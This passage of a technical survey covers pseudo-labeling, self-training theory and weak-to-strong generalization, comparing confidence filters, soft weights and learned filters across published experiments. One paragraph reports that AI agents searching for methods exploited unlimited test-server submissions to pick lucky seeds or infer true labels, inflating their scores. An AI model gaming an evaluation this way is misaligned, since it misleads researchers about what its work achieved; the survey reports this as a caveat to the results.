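Accuracy on ImageNet was 87.6% after one round with the largest network, 88.1% after two and 88.4% after three. The third round also used twice as many unlabeled images per labeled image, so relabeling may not explain all of that round's gain.

The noise in step 3 is essential. Without it, a student with the same architecture and inputs as the teacher could match the teacher's soft labels perfectly by copying it, and would learn nothing new. Larger students did better, as in weak-to-strong training.

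The method makes little use of confidence. Before training, a small network removed images with confidence below 0.3 from the unlabeled pool. The selection therefore stayed much the same while the labels improved, whereas an adaptive threshold on a frozen labeler changes only the selection. One-hot labels lowered accuracy when the pool included low-confidence images, so a loose filter is safer with soft labels.

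The paper also argues against taking labels from a model that is still training. Early on, the model's predictions are inaccurate and uncertain, so training needs a confidence filter or a gradually increasing loss weight, and these add settings that are hard to tune at scale. ImageNet had enough labeled images to train a good teacher first, but 40 labels may not be enough.

Relabeling risks drift, because after the first round the labels come from a student rather than directly from the original supervisor. If that student has misunderstood the task, the next student learns the misunderstanding. Noisy Student limits this by including the true ImageNet labels in every round, but someone whose only supervision is a weak model has no true labels to include.

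In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested a chain of this kind on chess puzzles, with each student becoming the teacher of a larger one. A filter trained on puzzles with true labels selected the moves that were probably right, and each student learned from those. The final 14-billion-parameter model solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model's filtered labels. Without the filter, relabeling helped less, raising accuracy from 38.1% to 39.1%.

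Updating the labeler more often can also work. *A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR* (2026) trains a speech recognizer across many users' devices. Each device receives a shared model, trains it on local recordings and returns the update. Earlier systems labeled the recordings with the original model or with a shared model held fixed during each round, partly to keep the labeler from drifting. Labeling with the local model as it trained gave fewer word errors, and errors fell further the later in local training the labels were made. The full recipe also stabilizes the updates to the shared model, so this result is weak evidence that a labeler can safely change without any control.

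*Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) updates the teacher according to how well the student does on labeled examples. Both models fitted their training data more slowly than a supervised model did, because the teacher kept changing its labels in response to the student. The paper interprets this as protection against confirmation bias. The method requires access to the teacher's weights, so it can't be used when the teacher is a set of hand-written rules or, in most cases, a commercial model.

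### When a student can beat its labeler

A student can correct some of a frozen labeler's mistakes without relabeling. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, under conditions on how examples relate to their neighbors. Two photographs are neighbors if slight changes to each could produce the same image.

Let Pᵢ(V) be the share of class i that lies in a set V, and N(V) the set of all neighbors of V, including V itself. The class has (a, c)-expansion if

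Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1} for every V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a

Every small group of dog photographs has many other dog photographs as neighbors. A second condition, separation, requires that altering a photograph rarely changes its true class, with the share of exceptions at most μ.

The theorem applies if the labeler is wrong on less than a third of every class and groups of up to that size expand more than threefold. The constant c is then the expansion factor or 1 divided by the labeler's worst error rate in any class, whichever is smaller. The student minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities, its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency between altered copies. Its error is then at most

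2/(c − 1) · (labeler's error) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

Suppose the labeler calls 200 of 1,000 dogs cats, c is 5 and μ is 0. If a perfectly consistent student copies 100 of these mistakes, it must also call all their neighbors cats, so it calls at least 500 dogs cats, including the original 100. At most 200 of them have wrong labels, so the student contradicts at least 300 correct labels, but correcting the 100 mistakes would contradict only 100 wrong ones. By this count, the student can keep at most 50 of the labeler's mistakes. It may also add up to 50 new ones, so its error is at most 10%, half the labeler's.

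This argument uses no confidence threshold, and the labeler never changes. The correction comes from consistency training, and stronger augmentation helps by giving each example more neighbors, as long as it doesn't change the true class. The theorem also suggests why relabeling can help. With c still at 5, μ at 1% and an initial error of 20%, the limit on the error is 12.5% after one round and 8.75% after two, if the mistakes stay evenly spread over the classes. Further rounds lower the limit, but never below 5%.

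The conditions are hard to check because expansion is a property of all possible images, and the images in a training set are too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues looked for supporting examples among images from a generative model. They also assume that the student's answers almost never change under any allowed alteration, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

### Rejected examples

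A threshold leaves some examples with no label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that adapting the earlier theorem to this case requires labels for at least two-thirds of the data. The paper's own theorems have no such minimum. They treat pseudo-label correction, where the student is more accurate than the labeler on the accepted examples, separately from coverage expansion, where the student does well on the rejected ones.

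Let α be the impurity within a class and d the student's rate of disagreement with the accepted labels. The expansion constant c now compares shares of two groups. For correction, c = 1 means roughly that half of the correctly labeled examples have neighbors among half of the mislabeled ones. Leaving out the terms for examples where the student's answer is unstable, and for very small groups, the limits are

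error on accepted examples ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

error on rejected examples ≤ (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

When α is 10%, d is 14% and c is 1, the student's error is at most 9% on the accepted examples and at most 5% on the rejected ones. At c = 1, the limit for rejected examples is the error we would calculate from the disagreement if the student's mistakes were independent of the labeler's.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDB movie reviews. Their labeler was a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on the output of a pretrained text model. The student's errors are the worst of five runs:

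| True class | Rule's error | Student's error on labeled reviews (limit) | Student's error on unlabeled reviews (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% (5%) | 16% (37%) |
| Positive | 33% | 35% (37%) | 29% (33%) |

The limits come from tighter versions of the two formulas. The student corrected the rule on negative reviews but not on positive ones, where the measured expansion was lower (0.50, compared with 0.85 on negative reviews). It also did much better than guessing on reviews that the rule had left unlabeled. Finding the worst-expanding group exactly is infeasible, so Lang and colleagues used a heuristic, which can overstate the expansion and make the limits look too favorable.

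The result depended on the choice of student. A classifier that only counts words could fit the same labels perfectly using only "incredible" and "horrible". It would repeat every mistake in the labels and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

### What this implies for discarding labels

When a frozen labeler permanently rejects some examples, the student may still classify them correctly if they resemble accepted ones. The risk of misclassification is greatest when a threshold removes an entire region of the data, such as all the rabbits or every review written in dialect, because nothing similar remains in training.

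Discarding correct labels can also make the remaining mistakes easier for the student to copy. In the example with 1,000 dogs, suppose a threshold removes the 300 correctly labeled neighbors of the 100 copied mistakes, along with the other 100 wrong labels. Impurity falls from 20% to 17%. But no correct label now contradicts the remaining mistakes, so the student can copy them without fitting the correct labels any worse. This could happen if the labeler is confidently wrong about one kind of dog and unsure about similar ones.

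Filters based on neighboring examples avoid part of this problem. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022) uses the cut statistic, which favors examples whose weak labels agree with those of nearby examples in a pretrained model's representation. Selecting a subset this way improved the final model, sometimes by a large margin, even when that model used a powerful representation. This happened even though the theory might suggest that filtering is redundant, because a good student should correct isolated mistakes without it. Discarding some fixed labels can therefore help, and the filter doesn't have to use the labeler's confidence.

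Label accuracy alone is an unreliable way to choose among filters. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes students that are linear in their training labels, with error measured by squared distance. Such a student picks up only the part of the labeler's error that it can represent. In one example, the labelers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

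They also construct two situations with identical unlabeled data and identical weak labels, where training on one labeler's output helps in the first and hurts in the second. No analysis of confidence or agreement could tell the two apart, even with unlimited unlabeled data. Telling them apart requires some true labels, and the most direct way to use those is to compare students trained on different accepted sets, including one that keeps every weak label.

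## Experiments with a weaker supervisor

Researchers at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong training in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that problem, they used small language models to supervise larger ones:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half the data, with true labels. This is the supervisor.
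2. Use its predictions as labels for the other half.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The supervisor labels the data once, so FreeMatch and similar rules would soon settle at a fixed threshold. Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

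In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. A simple classifier trained on a newer vision model's features reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels. It therefore recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 41.5%, of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels. A smaller student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with true labels, so it recovered 58% of its gap while classifying fewer images correctly. The measure becomes unstable when the student's accuracy with true labels is close to the supervisor's accuracy, and it can exceed 100% or fall below zero.

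### Results by task and size of the gap

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. Reward modeling, the third task in the table, means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language data sets, two classes each | Over 20% with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
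| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; over 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Little change |

Passing the labels through two models of intermediate size, each trained on the previous model's labels, helped on chess. It brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modeling.

Students also overfitted to their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modeling, when the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell before the end of the first epoch. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have added about 15 points to the performance gap recovered, but finding that point requires true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives similar advice based on theory, recommending an accurate,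 well-calibrated supervisor and warning against training the student for too long.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

To reduce this imitation, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers:

L = (1 − α) · H(w, s) + α · H(ŝ, s)

Here s is the student's output, w is the supervisor's soft label, and ŝ is s turned into a one-hot label. H is cross-entropy, as before. The first term trains the student to match the supervisor. The second raises the probability the student gives its own answer, even where the supervisor's label differs.

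The weight α rises linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. During this warm-up the student learns mainly from the supervisor, so its own early answers, which may be poor, have little effect.

All the language tasks have two classes, "yes" and "no", and ŝ is "yes" if the student's probability of "yes" is above a threshold t. In every batch, the algorithm sets t so that exactly half the examples are above it. If a batch of four has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the last two become "no", although both are above 0.5. This keeps the student from drifting toward the same answer for every example. It assumes balanced classes; for unbalanced data, the share of examples above t has to come from the supervisor's predictions. The balancing made little difference for most models and data sets but helped significantly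 in a few settings.

Training on the two terms together is equivalent to training on the mixed label (1 − α)w + αŝ. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 and ŝ is "yes". At α = 0.5, the mixed label is 0.55, which still favors "yes". Once α reaches 0.5, the mixed label cannot favor the class opposite to ŝ. The supervisor can still change the outcome indirectly, because a student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and trains toward 0.55 becomes less confident and may fall below t in a later batch.

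The loss resembles FixMatch's, but its threshold has a different function:

| | FixMatch | Auxiliary confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside labels | True labels on a separate labeled set | The supervisor's soft labels on every example |
| Source of the model's own labels | A lightly altered copy, for training on a heavily altered one | The same unaltered example |
| Threshold | Fixed at 0.95; decides whether an image counts | Reset in each batch; decides which class the label names |
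| Examples left out | Those below the threshold | None |
| Weight of the model's own labels | 1 throughout | Rises from 0 to 0.5 or 0.75 |

FixMatch failed when Sohn and colleagues used light alterations for both labeling and training. The confidence loss uses no altered copies, so the supervisor's labels and the balancing probably prevent a similar collapse. Burns and colleagues tried a form of consistency training in which the student model rephrased each text, but found no improvement on a few language data sets. The test was preliminary, and paraphrases may be a poor substitute for image distortions.

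The confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

Later results are less impressive. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested the loss with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student and GPT-2 as the supervisor. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 82.2% on science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from 65.9% to 62.2%, below GPT-2's own 64.9%. The research group EleutherAI tested several modifications on 21 language data sets and found possible signs of consistent improvement only for a version of this loss.

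### Selecting labels by confidence or agreement

Burns and colleagues also tried an ordinary confidence filter, which kept the 5% to 20% of labels in each class with the highest supervisor confidence. On both language tasks and chess, it helped when only about 60% of the labels were right and stopped helping at 70% to 80%. This is probably because the filter discards at least 80% of the data, which is too much to lose when most labels are already right. Poor calibration doesn't explain the result, since they describe the supervisors as usually well calibrated.

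Less severe filters have done better. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, sampled ten answers to each math problem from the supervisor and kept the most common answer if enough of the ten agreed. Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B supervised DeepSeek 67B. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and MATH harder ones. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent:

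| Agreement required | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.2 | 27.2 | 62.4 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 79.4 | 27.2 | 68.7 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 79.0 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 16.4 |
| 90% | 80.1 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.2 | 22.6 | 67.6 | – |
| True labels | 80.4 | 33.2 | 75.7 | 19.6 |

Training with the best threshold scored 4.4 to 8.7 points higher than training on every label. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the best threshold was chosen using the same test results, and the MATH test has only 500 problems. On a larger test of about 5,000 problems, DeepSeek's 30% filter scored 19.96% and true labels scored 20.12%, so the filter's apparent lead over true labels was probably chance. Part of the gain may also come from using the most common of ten answers as the label.

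On MATH, the strictest filters did worse than no filter, even though the labels they kept were more accurate. Stricter thresholds tended to remove the harder problems. Average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale of one to five, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues recovered some of the rejected problems by having the trained student answer them and then training a fresh copy on both sets. With Llama on GSM8K and a first threshold of 60%, this raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.5% when they also filtered the student's answers by agreement. Without that second filter, accuracy fell to 78.8%. On science questions with two possible answers, where the supervisor was already 83.8% accurate, a simple confidence cutoff raised a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy only from 88.6% to 89.4%.

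### Filters that learn from true labels

The chess filter described in the previous section came from a wider comparison. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each label was right. It learned this from questions with true labels, which for the knowledge and math tasks came from a different data set. They then compared it with other ways of choosing the same number of labels. These are average accuracies in percent over eight pairs of supervisor and student for knowledge and chess, and four for math:

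| Selection rule | World knowledge | Competition math | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.8 | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| Highest token probability | 71.9 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Highest stated confidence | – | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned filter | 74.2 | 26.0 | 34.8 |
| Random, with true labels | 74.3 | 26.9 | 37.0 |

Token probability was almost useless for the knowledge questions, although its average rose to 73.4% when the supervisor's prompt included five worked examples. The comparison doesn't measure the gain over using every label, because even the random rule used only a subset.

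Cleaner labels explain only part of the filter's advantage. The chess labels it kept were 95% correct, and replacing the other 5% with the official solutions slightly lowered the largest student's accuracy, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Training on random puzzles with official solutions gave 39.9%, so the choice of puzzles mattered even when every label was right. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, but random puzzles of matching difficulty helped only the smaller students.

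The same scores can set a threshold for a chosen error rate. Given n accepted examples with true labels and an observed error rate r, the true error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With a limit of 10%, Uzunoğlu and colleagues obtained a threshold of 0.895, which kept 16.1% of the labels. The method needs a fair number of true labels because, at 95% confidence, the bound falls to 10% only with 150 accepted examples, even if none is wrong. Choosing the best of many thresholds also weakens the guarantee unless the calculation accounts for this selection.

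*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used the student's own labels wherever the student's estimated chance of knowing the answer was above 0.8. The full method improved on plain fine-tuning by 2.8 to 5.4 points with GPT-2 as the supervisor and by about 2.5 points with a stronger supervisor. It needs true labels from another data set to train the estimator.

### Weights and automated searches

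In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) compared weighting preference labels by the supervisor's confidence with dropping labels below a confidence cutoff. A preference label records which of two replies is better. If the supervisor gives its preferred reply a probability p, the label's weight is 2p − 1, so a label at 0.75 has a weight of 0.5 and a label at 0.5 has a weight of 0. If the probabilities are calibrated, the weight equals the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong.

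The supervisors had 125 million and 0.5 billion parameters, and the students had 1.3 and 7 billion. The score is how often a separate reward model rates the student's reply after preference training above its reply before. Over six combinations of models and data, weighting the labels averaged 72.3%, keeping the most confident 30% averaged 68.5%, and keeping 40% averaged 67.5%. Weighting won all six comparisons, but each result comes from a single run, and one gain of 12.1 points over the 30% cutoff accounts for more than half of the average difference. On the combined data, weighting scored 3.2 points higher for both students than an earlier method that used every label equally. The earlier method also trained its supervisor differently, and that supervisor was less accurate, so the weights don't explain all of the gain.

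Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. On chat preferences, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods, including training on confident labels, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents' methods included these:

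| Rule | Share of labels used | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep labels that fit the student's own grouping of the examples, balanced by class | 50% | 75% |
| Train on the most confident half, then on everything | 50%, then 100% | 68% |
| Resample by agreement with a signal from the student's activations, then refine the student without labels | Varies by weight | 93% |

The agents could submit answers to the test server without limit, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds or work out true labels, so these scores are probably too high. The best method, which recovered 97%, still carried over to new math and coding data. A different method, which scored 78%, gained only 0.5 points, within the noise, when Wen and colleagues tried it with a much larger model and their production training system.

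### The semi-supervised lessons, one by one

| Lesson from semi-supervised learning | Status with a weaker supervisor |
|---|---|
| Record quantity and impurity | Tested and supported |
| Treat classes separately | Class-wise thresholds supported by argument only |
| Prefer soft weights to a cutoff | Tested and supported, in one set of experiments |
| Accept more labels early | Contradicted by one weak result |
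| Expect gains mainly when supervision is scarce | Tested for poor labels, with mixed results |

**Quantity and impurity.** In the MATH results, stricter filters made the labels cleaner but the student worse, which is a reason to record both the quantity and the impurity of the accepted labels. The results also suggest recording the difficulty and topics of the accepted examples, which neither number measures.

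**Separate classes.** Burns and colleagues' filter and the agents' 50% rule both balance the accepted labels by class, but neither experiment compares this with an unbalanced version. The balancing inside the confidence loss, which usually made little difference, acts on the student's predictions rather than the supervisor's labels. The evidence that group sizes matter in general is better. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) show in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* that the student's gain shrinks with the square of the difference between a minority group's share in the supervisor's training data and its share in the unlabeled data. They improve the student by retraining it on the examples where it is most confident, without a separate threshold for each class.

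**Soft weights.** A useful weight has to approach zero for labels that carry no information. When Afzali and colleagues used p itself as the weight, even a label no better than a coin flip kept a weight of 0.5, and the average for the Qwen models fell from 72.7% to 69.4%.

**Accepting more labels early.** A lenient threshold early in training makes sense when the labels will improve, but a frozen supervisor's labels never do. The agents' curriculum started with the confident half instead, and recovered far more of the gap than the human-tuned methods. However, Wen and colleagues don't report results for the opposite order. The overfitting in Burns and colleagues' experiments is an argument for accepting more labels early and fewer late, since students tend to pick up the supervisor's mistakes late in training.

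A weaker supervisor can provide plenty of labels, but they are often inaccurate, so its accuracy is the closest equivalent of the label budget in semi-supervised learning. Burns and colleagues' filter helped only when labels were very inaccurate, and replacing the supervisor's labels with the student's own helped more when the supervisor was GPT-2 than when it was a better model. Yet the agreement filter gained five points on GSM8K with a supervisor that was 74.8% accurate. The accuracy at which filtering stops being useful evidently depends on the task and the filter.

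### Two differences that limit the comparison

A supervisor's mistakes can be confident and consistent. In self-training, the model's mistakes may change as it learns, but a frozen supervisor can mislabel the same kind of example every time, which makes the mistake easy for the student to learn. Burns and colleagues tested this by building supervisors with equal accuracy but different kinds of error. The student became much more accurate than its supervisor when the wrong labels were random, but barely improved on the supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's reasoning exactly.

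A second supervisor might expose such mistakes. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates confidence from a group of weak models for a similar reason. But agreement helps little if the models share their mistakes. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' knowledge tests, keeping only the labels on which two supervisors agreed gave an average of 72.0%, almost the same as random selection.

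The student may also know the task already. A network that starts from random weights with 40 labels has to learn what a cat looks like from its pseudo-labels. By contrast, Qwen3-14B answered 79.4% of the knowledge questions correctly before fine-tuning, while its supervisor answered 52.6% correctly. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student to 86.0%, and the learned filter added 1.1 points. In such cases the labels mostly bring out knowledge the student already has, so a small set of accepted labels may be enough.

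Training on a much weaker supervisor's labels can make a capable student worse, as it did for some of Burns and colleagues' students on chess, which did better without fine-tuning. An evaluation of any filter therefore needs a baseline in which the student gets a good prompt and no fine-tuning.
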